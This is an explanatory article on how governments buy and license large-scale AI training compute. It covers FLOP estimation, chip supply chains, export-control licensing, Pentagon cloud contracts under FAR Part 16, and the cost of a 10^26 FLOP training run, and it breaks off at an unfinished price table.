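# Government procurement and licensing of large-scale AI training compute

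## Training compute, and what it means to buy or license it

Training compute means either the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model or the hardware capacity that performs them. Governments buy this capacity, often by contract from companies that run large data centers. They also forbid anyone without a license from doing certain things with it, such as exporting the fastest chips. Some researchers have proposed that developers should also need a license to start a very large training run.

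Governments take an interest in compute because it contributes to AI progress. Sastry, Heim and colleagues reported in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the number of operations used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010. Chips improved much more slowly, so developers made up the difference by paying for more of them.

### Training runs and inference

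A model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During a training run, software feeds the model examples, such as passages of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the developer has a file of parameters that anyone with access can copy. Inference means using the finished model, for example to answer a question, without changing its parameters.

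A single inference uses far less computing than a training run. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But popular services answer millions of people, and inference takes the larger share of AI computing overall. Estimates that Sastry and colleagues collected from around 2020 range from 60 percent of Google's machine-learning energy to 90 percent of Amazon's workload. The same chips can handle both training and inference, so counting the chips in a country does not show how much training happens there.

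The difference affects where a government can step in. Training needs a large installation for weeks or months. After that, thieves can steal the file or the developer can publish it, and it can then run on small groups of machines that no regulator can find. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on using models would not be enough against the most severe risks without rules on developing them. They also acknowledge that cheap improvements after training can change what a model can do, which weakens their position.

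### Counting the operations

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. Hardware speed is a rate, in FLOP per second. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give a formula that connects the two:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds

A chip's peak performance is the manufacturer's rating. Actual training runs fall well short of it because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method behind a widely used database of AI models, puts large runs at usually 30 to 50 percent of peak.

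Epoch AI estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. Its developer reported about 2,500 chip-days, or 216 million chip-seconds, on the Nvidia V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. The run would total 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP at full speed, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP at an assumed 30 percent of peak. The total depends on the number of chips multiplied by the time they run, so 2,500 chips for one day and 25 chips for a hundred days give the same result. A developer who trains slowly on fewer chips may therefore fall outside a rule based on cluster size but would still be covered by one based on FLOP.

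Training compute can also be estimated from the model instead of the hardware. Processing each example takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. The total is about six operations × parameters × training examples × passes over the data. Epoch AI prefers this method when the developer has published enough detail, because it doesn't require a guess about hardware utilization. The estimates are less certain when developers publish little. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 either way for its best-documented entries and about 31 for its speculative ones, which include GPT-4. Checking whether a model exceeds a compute threshold, the amount above which a legal duty applies, therefore depends heavily on the developer's own records.

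The formula also shows why large runs need so many chips. According to Epoch AI, the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. An Nvidia H100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of that peak, one chip would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to finish in 90 days.

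Those chips have to work as one machine. Engineers split the examples, and often the model itself, among the accelerators, which must exchange intermediate results throughout the run. Thirty thousand accelerators scattered over a hundred sites with ordinary connections are therefore a poor substitute for the same number in one hall. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculated that in a three-month run, moving data starts to waste a significant part of the hardware's capacity above about 10^28 FLOP. Better methods could raise that limit, but buyers of training compute would still be paying for the network as well as the chips.

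*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Swiss institutions trained Apertus, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on the national supercomputer Alps. The largest run used up to 4,096 accelerators and took about three months and more than 6 million chip-hours. A buyer has to provide for more compute than the final run uses. For the follow-up model, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists roughly 2 million chip-hours of logged production training, against 9 million allocated over the whole project. The smaller figure leaves out tests, later tuning and idle reservations.

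### From chip designer to developer

Accelerators pass through many hands before anyone trains a model on them.

| Link in the chain | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer | Draws up the circuits | Nvidia |
| Fabricator | Makes the circuits on silicon wafers | TSMC |
| Packager | Joins processor and memory in one unit and tests it | TSMC, outsourced assembly and test firms |
| Server maker | Builds the chips into networked machines | Hewlett Packard Enterprise |
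| Data-center operator | Provides the building, power and cooling | Swiss National Supercomputing Centre |
| Compute provider or reseller | Rents out access to accelerators | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, smaller firms |
| Developer | Trains the model | xAI, OpenAI, universities |

Very few firms operate near the top of the AI chip supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* attributes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Figures from the early 2020s put Nvidia's share of the market for data-center graphics chips, the main kind of accelerator, at over 90 percent. Packaging can limit chip supply as much as fabrication does. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, an earlier forecast, named advanced packaging and high-bandwidth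 memory as the constraints on supply.

Farther down the supply chain, the number of parties grows, though unevenly. Sastry and colleagues described the cloud market outside China as dominated by three hyperscalers, the largest compute providers, which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each has many customers, some of which resell capacity. Even one building can involve several companies. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a US rule, since rescinded, that was written to cover cases where different parties own the data center, guard it, own the servers, secure the software and use the computing power. A government that wants to reach every advanced chip can start with a handful of manufacturers, but finding out who is using a given chip on a given day means dealing with the many cloud providers, resellers and customers farther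 down the chain.

### Why compute is easier to govern than data or code

Sastry and colleagues base their case on four properties of compute: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and few firms make it. Data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, only partly share these properties.

Detecting a training cluster depends on its size. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power demand by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for the overheads of an efficient building. For 32,000 H100s at 700 watts each, that comes to about 44 megawatts. A cluster that large needs a grid connection, cooling plant and building permits, but an operator can still hide it underground or inside another industrial facility. Satellite images show only that a data center exists, and most large data centers host ordinary computing.

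Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging it. Access to a published algorithm can't be controlled this way. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed. But companies can use accelerators they don't hold, by connecting over a network to someone else's data center, which lawyers call remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how companies headquartered in China, which could not lawfully buy the most advanced accelerators, appeared to be free to rent time on them in data centers elsewhere, while chip imports into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soared.

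Hardware is easy to quantify, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Training runs are harder to quantify, for the reasons given above, and what governments ultimately care about is harder still. The number of operations is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and better algorithms achieve the same result with fewer of them. Concentration depends on markets that may change. Sastry and colleagues note the worry that export controls will speed up China's efforts to build its own supply chain, and the reply that China was already working on one before the 2022 controls.

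Together, the four properties make a good case that governments can control large concentrations of accelerators, but they do not establish that governments should. The same paper warns that such control could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and put too much power in few hands. To limit these risks, it proposes exempting small-scale and non-AI computing.

### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if it is fit for both civilian and military or otherwise dangerous purposes. Accelerators are an extreme case because they multiply numbers in the same way whether those numbers describe air pressure or the proteins of a pathogen. Alps hosts a platform for climate and weather prediction alongside one for machine learning. Coles and colleagues explain that its engineers can move machines between the two by changing a label in the management software and reconfiguring them. If the same chip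 can train both a weather model and a weapons-relevant model, inspecting it will not show which one it is being used for.

Lawmakers therefore have to distinguish chips by something other than their function. One option is speed. US export controls target data-center accelerators and spare most gaming chips, although gaming chips keep getting faster. Other rules depend on who the user is, the declared purpose or the amount of computing. This overlap in function helps governments as buyers, because one commercial data center can serve both a weather service and an army if it meets the army's security requirements.

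### What a purchase binds and what a license binds

When a government buys compute, it pays a company for machine time and attaches conditions to the contract. A company that dislikes the conditions can decline and continue serving other customers. The government may also build and own the hardware, or give researchers credits for commercial clouds. Sastry and colleagues point out that credits are quicker to arrange because they don't require a new institution, but that they can strengthen the largest providers. For countries other than the United States and China, credits may also deepen dependence on foreign companies.

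A licensing requirement applies to everyone who wants to do the licensed activity, including companies that have never sold anything to the government. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most US export controls on commercial goods, issued a rule of this kind in November 2026. Part of it covers "Super Intelligence" semiconductors, which are AI chips. Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026 told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (SI), and MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the new term covers the same technologies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center that already has its chips can need authorization if it starts renting enough of their capacity to companies headquartered in China.

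Licensing with that reach needs a legal basis that buying does not need in the same way. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads the new rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority and notes that BIS had supported a bill to grant that authority. Licensing also provides no computing power, so it can stop or delay a training run but cannot give a university the chips for one.

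Buying compute is the natural way for governments to support public research. Private companies hold most AI compute, and the US National AI Research Resource, its British counterpart and the European Union's EuroHPC program exist partly to give others access to compute. Licensing could work against this aim. Its critics expect it to raise barriers to competition and let established companies shape the rules in their favor.

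Safety is a reason to license frontier training, meaning the development of the most capable models. A condition in a purchase contract does not bind a developer that can do without the government's business, and that developer may be the one whose training run worries the regulator. The UN board outlines a system in which developers register before a large run and compute providers check the registration before granting access. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, few developers would have to apply at first. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a fixed threshold would cover more models each year.

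For national security, a government buys compute for its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, and it licenses exports to keep similar capacity from its rivals. Both policies can apply to the same company, such as a hyperscaler that sells computing to the military and also needs permission to equip a data center abroad.

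## How indefinite-delivery contracts work, as the Pentagon's cloud purchases show

An agency that expects to buy computing power for several years usually knows what kind it wants but not how much or when, so a contract with a fixed quantity and delivery date would force it to guess. US agencies can instead sign an indefinite-delivery contract, which sets the terms and period but leaves quantities or dates to later orders. The Pentagon buys commercial cloud services this way. It first tried a contract with one company, then contracts with four, and in September 2026 it invited offers for a successor with more than twice the spending limit.

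The rules for indefinite-delivery contracts are in Part 16 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which US agencies follow when they buy goods and services. *Cloud Computing* (2026), by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that President Trump ordered officials in April 2025 to cut the FAR back to what statute and efficient buying require. The council that oversees the FAR released replacement text that year. Agencies apply the new text through class deviations, which instruct contracting officers (the officials who sign contracts) to depart from the formal regulation. DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 16* (2026) tells military buyers to use the new Part 16 from March 16, 2026.

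The council proposed a permanent version of Part 16 on September 18, 2026. According to *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), a tracker kept by the law firm Wiley, this round of proposals goes further than the interim text, so details may still change.

### Three kinds of contract

The interim text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, provides for three kinds of indefinite-delivery contract. A definite-quantity contract fixes the total, so the agency has to know the exact amount when it signs, but leaves the delivery schedule to later orders. For example, an agency could buy two million hours of accelerator time for the coming year and schedule them as its projects become ready.

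Under a requirements contract, the agency promises to buy everything it needs of a certain kind from one company, and the company promises to supply it, within stated limits. The contract includes a realistic estimate of the total, but the government does not guarantee that it will buy that much. The exclusive promise could become a burden when buying computing, because the agency would still be bound to its supplier if a rival brought out a better accelerator two years later.

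An indefinite-quantity contract (IDIQ) lets an agency order any amount between a set minimum and maximum. The contract is not exclusive, so the agency can sign similar ones with several companies and choose among them for each order. The Pentagon chose this form for its current cloud contracts.

### What the government promises

The minimum makes an IDIQ binding. It must be more than a token amount, but it should not exceed what the government is fairly certain to order. The maximum, or ceiling, is the most the agency may order, and the company must deliver up to that limit if asked. A contracting officer can set the ceiling from market research, past contracts or a survey of likely users. The ceiling therefore reflects how much demand officials think possible, and the government may buy far less.

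The contract also has an ordering period. For the Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard, it can initially last up to five years, and extensions can bring the total to ten. A longer period requires a written finding of exceptional circumstances from the head of the agency. Work under an order can continue after the ordering period ends.

Beyond the minimum, the government owes a company nothing until it places a task order, a single purchase under the contract. Every order has to fall within the contract's scope, period and ceiling. It states what the agency is buying, the quantity, the price and the schedule. It also includes accounting and appropriation data, which tie the purchase to money Congress has provided. Federal agencies normally can't commit money before Congress appropriates it, and much of their funding arrives one year at a time. Funding each order separately makes a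 ten-year contract with a ceiling in the billions practical, because the agency doesn't need the whole sum on the day of signing.

This arrangement leaves most of the risk of low demand with the seller. A compute provider that builds a data center because it has won a place on a large IDIQ is not guaranteed enough government work to fill it.

### Who gets each order

Contracting officers must prefer several awards to one, as far as practicable, when they set up an IDIQ. They can choose a single company for reasons such as better prices, lower administrative costs or work so specialized that only one firm can do it. Above an estimated $150 million, counting all options, a single award requires a written determination by the head of the agency on one of four grounds:

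- the expected orders are so closely connected that only one company can reasonably do the work;
- the contract allows only firm-fixed-price orders, at prices that it already sets;
- only one company is qualified and able to do the work at a reasonable price;
- exceptional circumstances make a single award necessary in the public interest, in which case the agency must also notify Congress.

When an agency awards contracts to several companies, much of the competition moves from the contract to the orders. The Defense Department may ignore price when it selects contract holders if it intends to accept every qualifying company. Its contracting officers must then consider price each time they place an order.

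The fair opportunity rule is supposed to keep this later competition open. It requires an agency to consider every holder of a multiple-award contract for each order, unless an exception applies. The *Contracting Cone*, an online guide from the Defense Acquisition University, notes that the rule generally applies above the micro-purchase threshold, the limit for very small purchases. The required steps increase with the value of the order. The next cutoff is the simplified acquisition threshold, below which agencies can use quicker buying procedures.

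| Value of the order | What the contracting officer must do |
|---|---|
| Above the micro-purchase threshold, up to the simplified acquisition threshold | Consider all holders fairly, though existing information may be enough to choose without asking for offers |
| Above the simplified acquisition threshold, up to $7.5 million | Notify all holders that offer the product or service, and consider every response |
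| Above $7.5 million | Also state the requirements clearly, allow reasonable time, disclose the main selection factors and their relative importance, and offer debriefings afterward |

Even at the top level, this process is less demanding than an ordinary federal competition. The contracting officer does not have to score the offers or write an evaluation plan, and can let companies present their proposals orally.

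An agency can give an order to one contract holder without competition if the need is too urgent to wait, or if only that holder can provide a unique or highly specialized service at the required quality. It can also do so if the order is a logical follow-on to one that every holder had a fair chance to win, if it satisfies a guaranteed minimum, or if a statute specifies the source. The Defense Department, NASA and the Coast Guard can also use the exceptions that apply to federal contracts generally.

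A contracting officer who uses an exception has to justify it in writing, and larger orders need approval from more senior officials. In the Defense Department, an order above $150 million needs approval from the senior procurement executive. For orders above the simplified acquisition threshold, the agency normally publishes the justification within 14 days, or within 30 days for an urgent order. It can withhold the justification if disclosure would compromise national security, as it could for classified computing.

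Companies that lose an order have limited ways to challenge the decision. They can protest to GAO, which audits agencies and also hears contract disputes, if the order exceeds $35 million at the Defense Department, NASA or the Coast Guard, or $10 million elsewhere. At or below those amounts, they can protest only if the order goes beyond the contract's scope, period or maximum value. They can also complain to an ombudsman, a senior official independent of the contracting officer.

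The rewrite kept much of this system and rearranged the text. *FAR Class Deviation 26-04*, the Department of Homeland Security's guide to the changes, points to one addition, a subsection on "on-ramps" and "off-ramps" during the ordering period. An on-ramp lets an agency add contract holders, and an off-ramp lets it remove a holder that performs badly, rarely competes or asks to leave. Contracts with an ordering period of more than five years must provide for on-ramps unless the contracting officer documents why they would not serve the government. New compute providers can grow large within a few years, and an agency with a ten-year contract that lacks an on-ramp would be unable to add them to it.

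### From JEDI to JWCC

The Pentagon's first attempt at a department-wide cloud contract was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a single award worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Officials justified choosing one company by citing the exception for fixed-price orders at prices set in the contract. Oracle sued before the award. In 2019 the US Court of Federal Claims agreed that the exception did not fit, because the winner would add services over time and nobody could set their prices in advance. The court still ruled against Oracle because the company had not met a separate requirement for entering the competition.

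Microsoft won JEDI in October 2019, and Amazon sued, alleging that pressure from President Trump had influenced the decision. The court halted work on the contract in February 2020. The Pentagon canceled it in July 2021, saying that its needs had changed and JEDI no longer met them. The losing companies had a strong reason to sue because, with a ten-year award going to one company, they could expect no other chance at the business for a decade.

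The replacement was the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In 2022 the Pentagon awarded JWCC contracts to Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Each company could compete for orders for computing, storage and related services. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which is part of the Pentagon, runs the program.

Reported figures for JWCC's size vary widely. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported in 2026 that the contract had generated more than $3.9 billion in task orders. Jeff Marshall, who directs DISA's hosting and computing work, told MeriTalk in a separate interview that there were 205 task orders with a "total lifecycle award" of just over $7.2 billion. The totals probably differ because a lifecycle figure would normally include later years and unexercised options. If the whole $7.2 billion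 counts against the contract's ceiling, the Pentagon has already assigned about 80 percent of that ceiling.

The reported values of a single order can differ widely. In November 2024 the Army ordered computing and storage from Amazon for its Enterprise Cloud Management Agency, including services for secret data. The Pentagon announced a contract worth $158 million. A copy of the federal procurement record on HigherGov, a site that collects contract data, lists a potential value of $886.2 million through April 2028. When the record was last updated in September 2025, the Army had obligated, or legally committed, $59.7 million, less than 7 percent of the potential value. An estimate of government demand for compute based on potential values would count the full $886.2 million.

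### Whether several awards produce competition

The same record also bears on whether four contract holders actually compete. It lists one bid, from Amazon.

The record does not show why the Army received only one bid. The order is listed as subject to fair opportunity, which suggests that the Army considered all four companies, but the reason listed for limited competition is "Only One Source - Other." According to the Pentagon's announcement, the Army solicited bids over the internet and received one. Google, Microsoft and Oracle may have seen the notice and chosen not to bid, or the Army may have used an exception to fair opportunity. The order's description also names Amazon's secret-level services. If the Army asked specifically for Amazon's product, the other three companies had nothing to offer. Current rules allow a brand-name requirement only if the brand is essential and market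 research shows that other products, even if modified, would not meet the need.

One order cannot show how common this is, and the Army's order is unusual at least for its size. At its full potential value, it would make up about 12 percent of the $7.2 billion that Marshall described. To find out how common this is, researchers would need the number of bids for all 205 orders and the reason in each case where only one company bid. They would probably have to read the underlying documents as well as the database, because the Army record contains contradictory fields.

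After an agency's first few orders, later ones may draw only one bid, because moving a working system from one cloud to another takes money and skilled staff. Eleven of the 24 agencies that GAO interviewed reported difficulties with using several cloud providers. Energy Department officials had trouble with the cost of moving data into and out of clouds, and Interior Department officials found that each provider reported costs differently. Agencies also need people who know each provider's tools. A competitor may therefore have to beat the current provider's price by enough to cover the cost of moving. The exception for logical follow-on orders can also let the agency skip a new competition.

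GAO distinguishes between having several clouds and having a multi-cloud system. In a multi-cloud system, an agency deliberately connects its providers so that, for instance, one can take over if another fails. If offices buy from different companies without coordinating, the agency ends up with networks that can't communicate. Engineers can make software easier to move by packaging it in containers, which bundle a program with what it needs to run. But providers' networks, storage and access controls differ, so staff still have to configure the containers for each provider. The Pentagon can choose among the four companies on its contract, but it has to do this engineering work before it can switch easily between them.

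Some officials report benefits from having more than one supplier. The Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that it uses an agreement with two cloud providers to make them compete. Defense officials said JWCC helped the department avoid depending on one vendor. Five agencies reported better discounts from resellers than from the cloud companies, which suggests that competition can also come from firms that own no data centers. These are officials' accounts of their own programs, and GAO did not compare the prices with what a single award would have cost.

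Training may be easier to move between providers than other work. A payroll system has to keep running during a move, but a training run ends, and a developer can start the next one elsewhere with a copy of the data and code. An agency can therefore ask for new bids between runs. Moving is harder if the data are very large or classified, or if engineers have adapted the software to one provider's own chips.

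### The Unified Cloud Marketplace

The Pentagon originally planned a direct successor called JWCC Next. In 2026 DISA turned it into a broader arrangement, the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace, with three tiers of suppliers under two procurements.

| Tier | Procurement | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | UCM Core | Hyperscalers |
| 2 | UCM Premier | Smaller infrastructure providers, software services and development platforms that already have provisional security authorization |
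| 3 | UCM Premier | Vendors of new or specialized technology that are still seeking authorization |

Tier 3 lets government customers try a product while its vendor seeks security authorization. Once the vendor is authorized, the product can move to tier 2 for wider use. DISA is also considering whether to admit providers that have passed civilian or intelligence-community security reviews but not the Pentagon's own.

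MeriTalk reports that DISA invited offers for UCM Core on September 8, 2026, with a potential value of $21.6 billion over ten years. That is 2.4 times the ceiling of JWCC. Ten years is the longest total period the rules allow without exceptional circumstances. Customers across the federal government, not only the military, will be able to use UCM Core. The competition is open to hyperscalers based in the United States, which had until September 11 to send questions and October 6 to submit offers.

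A long evaluation followed the close of bidding. Marshall had projected a Core award in the last quarter of fiscal year 2027 (July to September 2027), almost nine months after the deadline at the earliest. Marshall hoped to have the Premier contract out around the end of the first quarter of 2027, but JWCC Next had already missed the Pentagon's planned launch in the second quarter of fiscal year 2026.

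Draft documents for the new contract, which MeriTalk described in 2026, call for AI services at every classification level and for tools to label data, train models and deploy them. Core's contractors would have seven tasks, including interoperability and moving data between systems. These are among the problems that make switching providers expensive, so contract terms that address them could reduce the cost of leaving a provider. Whether the terms lead to more bids will depend on how strictly DISA enforces them.

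The tiers matter for training compute because some companies that rent out accelerators are not hyperscalers and would enter through tier 2, under the Premier procurement. Marshall wants users to see one marketplace and not think about contracts, but the contracts remain legally separate. The fair opportunity rule covers only the holders of the contract that an agency orders under. If an agency orders accelerators through Core, the rule doesn't require it to consider a cheaper offer from a specialist that holds only a Premier contract. An official who wants to compare such offers will have to look at both contracts before choosing one.

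### Separate contracts for each provider

In 2020, the CIA chose Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle for its Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E). Like JWCC, C2E lets the agency choose among several providers as needs arise. The CIA does not publish its orders, so outsiders cannot count how many companies bid on each one.

The Department of Homeland Security's Cumulus program gives each cloud provider its own contract. JWCC's four holders also have separate contracts, and Amazon's has its own number in the Army's record. But the JWCC contracts belong to one multiple-award arrangement with a shared ceiling, so fair opportunity applies among the holders.

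If an agency instead signs an independent single-award contract with each provider, the rule does not require the providers to compete for orders. Officials could place an order under Microsoft's contract without inviting Amazon to bid, so they would have to make any real comparison before choosing which contract to use. This saves time when a system already runs on one provider's cloud and a new competition would not change the outcome, but it also makes it easier to keep buying from the same provider out of habit. The head of the agency would have to make a separate determination for each such contract estimated above $150 million.

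### Paying for what an agency uses

Whichever contract an agency uses, it usually pays for cloud computing by consumption. Its staff start and stop machines as needed, and the provider measures the use and bills for it. Suppose a contract sets a price of $4 per hour on an accelerator, and an agency places an order for up to $10 million. The agency can use up to 2.5 million hours and pays only for the hours it uses.

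The FAR generally requires fixed-price contracts for commercial services, but an order with a fixed price per hour can meet that rule and still leave the agency unsure of its total cost. The government strengthened its preference for fixed-price contracts in 2026. *FAR Council Updates Class Deviation Text for Part 16* (2026), another Wiley publication, describes a July revision that sets dollar thresholds for required justifications, following an executive order that made fixed-price contracts the preferred type.

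Seventeen of the 24 agencies told GAO that they had trouble controlling cloud costs. Commerce Department officials said that systems moved from the department's own machines to the cloud needed a different amount of capacity than they had used before. This caused several years of uncertainty, especially for systems that nobody could safely switch off. If a bill exceeded the estimate, the department might not have the money to pay it. An agency that owns its servers pays most of the cost at the start, and heavy use adds comparatively little.

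Agencies can save money by monitoring their cloud spending more closely. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central buying agency, ran trials with seven agencies in which staff tracked spending as it happened and looked for waste. The Army found idle virtual machines and turned them off. Officials reported that one Army division avoided $15.3 million in costs and saved another $11.3 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported annual savings of about 40 percent. GSA officials expect agencies to spend about $7 billion on rented computing infrastructure from 2023 to 2028, and they estimate that wider use of these methods could save more than $2.35 billion of it. That estimate assumes that agencies can fully use the discounts that private customers get.

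Agencies often can't use the discounts that cloud companies give customers who commit to a certain amount of use for a fixed term, an arrangement called a reserved instance or savings plan. GSA officials told GAO that complex procurement requirements were among the barriers. This particularly matters for training, because a large run needs many accelerators at once for weeks or months, which gives a developer good reason to reserve them.

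GAO attributes part of the difficulty to the definitions in the FAR. Even after the 2025 changes, the regulation does not define cloud computing. Its definition of information technology is 20 years old, and its definition of a commercial product or service does not match how companies sell cloud computing. The new Part 16 still lists "computer usage charges", along with travel, as an example of a contractor's incidental costs. Fifteen agencies reported that outdated rules had impeded their cloud purchases. GAO suggested that Congress consider requiring new definitions. It also recommended that GSA act on cloud cost management, but GSA disagreed. GAO asked the council of federal chief information officers to address the problems of using several vendors, but the council did not comment.

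Congress also cannot easily see what the government is buying. GAO puts federal spending on cloud contracts at more than $10 billion a year, up from $2.3 billion a decade earlier, but it found the main procurement database too imprecise to add up cloud spending. The database allows only one product code per contract, based on the largest part of the purchase. Officials at 13 agencies said they had contracts with cloud services recorded under a different code, or with a cloud code that also covered other purchases. Some agencies keep better records of their own, but in the central database, accelerator time bought as a small part of a larger contract can be recorded only under the code for the rest of the purchase.

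## Ordering enough compute for a training run

A developer doing a large training run needs thousands of identical accelerators at once, in one place and with fast links between them, for weeks or months without interruption. Most cloud customers, by contrast, start with a few machines and add or drop them as their workload changes. An agency that pays for a large training run has to commit in advance to a number of accelerators and a length of time, and the price depends heavily on that commitment.

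The accelerators have to match because usually none can start the next batch of examples until the slowest has finished. A few older or poorly connected chips can hold up all the rest.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells standard reservations for training runs. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, the reserved servers are placed close together on a fast network, and customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead. In June 2026, AWS (2026) opened the service to buyers in GovCloud, its separate US regions for government and regulated industries, for periods of up to six months. One reservation can cover 64 servers, most of them with eight accelerators each. An organization can hold no more than 256 servers on any date, or 2,048 accelerators at eight per server. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 16 times as many H100s to finish in 90 days, so the agency would have to negotiate its own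 deal.

An agency that wants 32,500 chips for 90 days is asking for a quantity usually sold on four- or five-year contracts, but for the length of a short-term rental. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that companies rent most accelerators for at least six months, and that providers prefer contracts of two or three years. Clusters of 50 megawatts or more, about 24,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, typically go to AI developers for four or five years. Even small short-term orders can fail. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000*, a Chinese market report from September 2026, describes a customer who offered up to 100,000 yuan per server per month for three months, when the asking price for a one-year lease in the region was 87,000 yuan, and found no machines.

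### Terms that protect the run

| What the run needs | Term in the order | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical accelerators in one place for a fixed period | Reservation that names the chip, quantity, site and dates | Chips arrive late, in batches or at several sites, and the run cannot start |
| Fast links | Acceptance test on the whole cluster before payment starts | The agency pays full price for chips that spend much of their time waiting |
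| Steady operation | Availability target for the whole cluster | Each server meets its target, but the run keeps stopping |
| Quick repair | Spare servers, a repair deadline and credit for lost time | The agency pays for idle chips, and the provider has little reason to hurry |
| Room for delay | Option to extend at a price already set | Another customer takes the machines before the run ends |

In an acceptance test, the agency runs a sample of the real training job across the whole cluster and accepts delivery only if it reaches an agreed speed. Even small shortfalls in speed are expensive. If the chips achieve 36 percent of their peak speed instead of the expected 40 percent, a 90-day run takes 100 days and costs 11 percent more.

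An order for a training cluster needs to set an availability target for the cluster as a whole, because a target for each server can be met while some servers are down most of the time. Suppose a provider promises that each server will work 99.9 percent of the time. A cluster of 32,500 H100s has about 4,060 eight-chip servers. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them are working at a given moment is 0.999^4,060, or about 1.7 percent. On average, about four are down, so the order also needs to include spare servers to replace those that fail.

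Failures are routine at this scale. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. Developers regularly save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, so that a failure destroys only the work since the last copy. But every accelerator may sit idle while engineers find the fault and restart the run. At $3 per chip-hour, a one-hour stop on 32,500 chips wastes $97,500, while a credit that covered only the failed server would pay back $24.

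Some government contracts already allow such terms. The Department of the Interior's *DOI Cloud Contracts* describes a ten-year IDIQ contract that runs to 2034, allows reserved machines and is open to other agencies. Every proposal under it must set a baseline for each measure of service, explain how performance will be measured and state the penalty or remedy for missing the baseline. An agency could use this rule to require a credit for the idle time of the whole cluster.

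AWS's standard terms show why a buyer would want to negotiate. Customers pay the full reservation price up front and cannot cancel, so an agency whose data or security approval is late pays for machines it cannot use. Federal rules also generally restrict paying for services before receiving them. If AWS finds a fault in one of its UltraServers, which link many accelerators especially closely, it notifies the customer but generally leaves the machines running. To get a repair, the customer has to shut down everything in the reservation and open a support case. AWS says this avoids unplanned disruption, but a training run still has to stop completely for the repair.

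### What 10^26 FLOP costs

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent of that peak, the formula for training compute gives the size of the order:

- 989 trillion × 0.40 = about 396 trillion operations per second from each chip
- 10^26 ÷ 396 trillion = about 253 billion chip-seconds, or 70.2 million chip-hours
- 70.2 million ÷ 2,160 hours in 90 days = about 32,500 chips

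The price per hour is less certain. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for mid-October 2026. An index of actual deals with neoclouds, compute providers that specialize in accelerators, stood at $2.74, and the run would cost $192 million at that rate. The median advertised price was $3.53, which would bring the cost to $248 million.

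Hyperscalers' list prices are higher. *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026), by the consultancy IntuitionLabs, lists AWS's reservation price at $5.97 per H100-hour, which would bring the bill to $419 million. A buyer this large would expect a discount, and SemiAnalysis warns that posted prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay.

Nvidia's newer B200 has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second in the same number format, 2.3 times that of the H100. At 40 percent of peak, the run would take 30.9 million chip-hours, or 14,300 chips for 90 days. The B200 therefore saves money only if it rents for less than 2.3 times the price of the H100. It did at the neocloud Nebius, according to the October prices in Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). At AWS, it rented for 2.4 times the price of the H100, according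 to an August 2026 copy of *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Government buyers may not have the choice, because AWS's GovCloud reservations cover the B200 and the B300 but not the H100.

| Price and date | Chip | Per chip-hour | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
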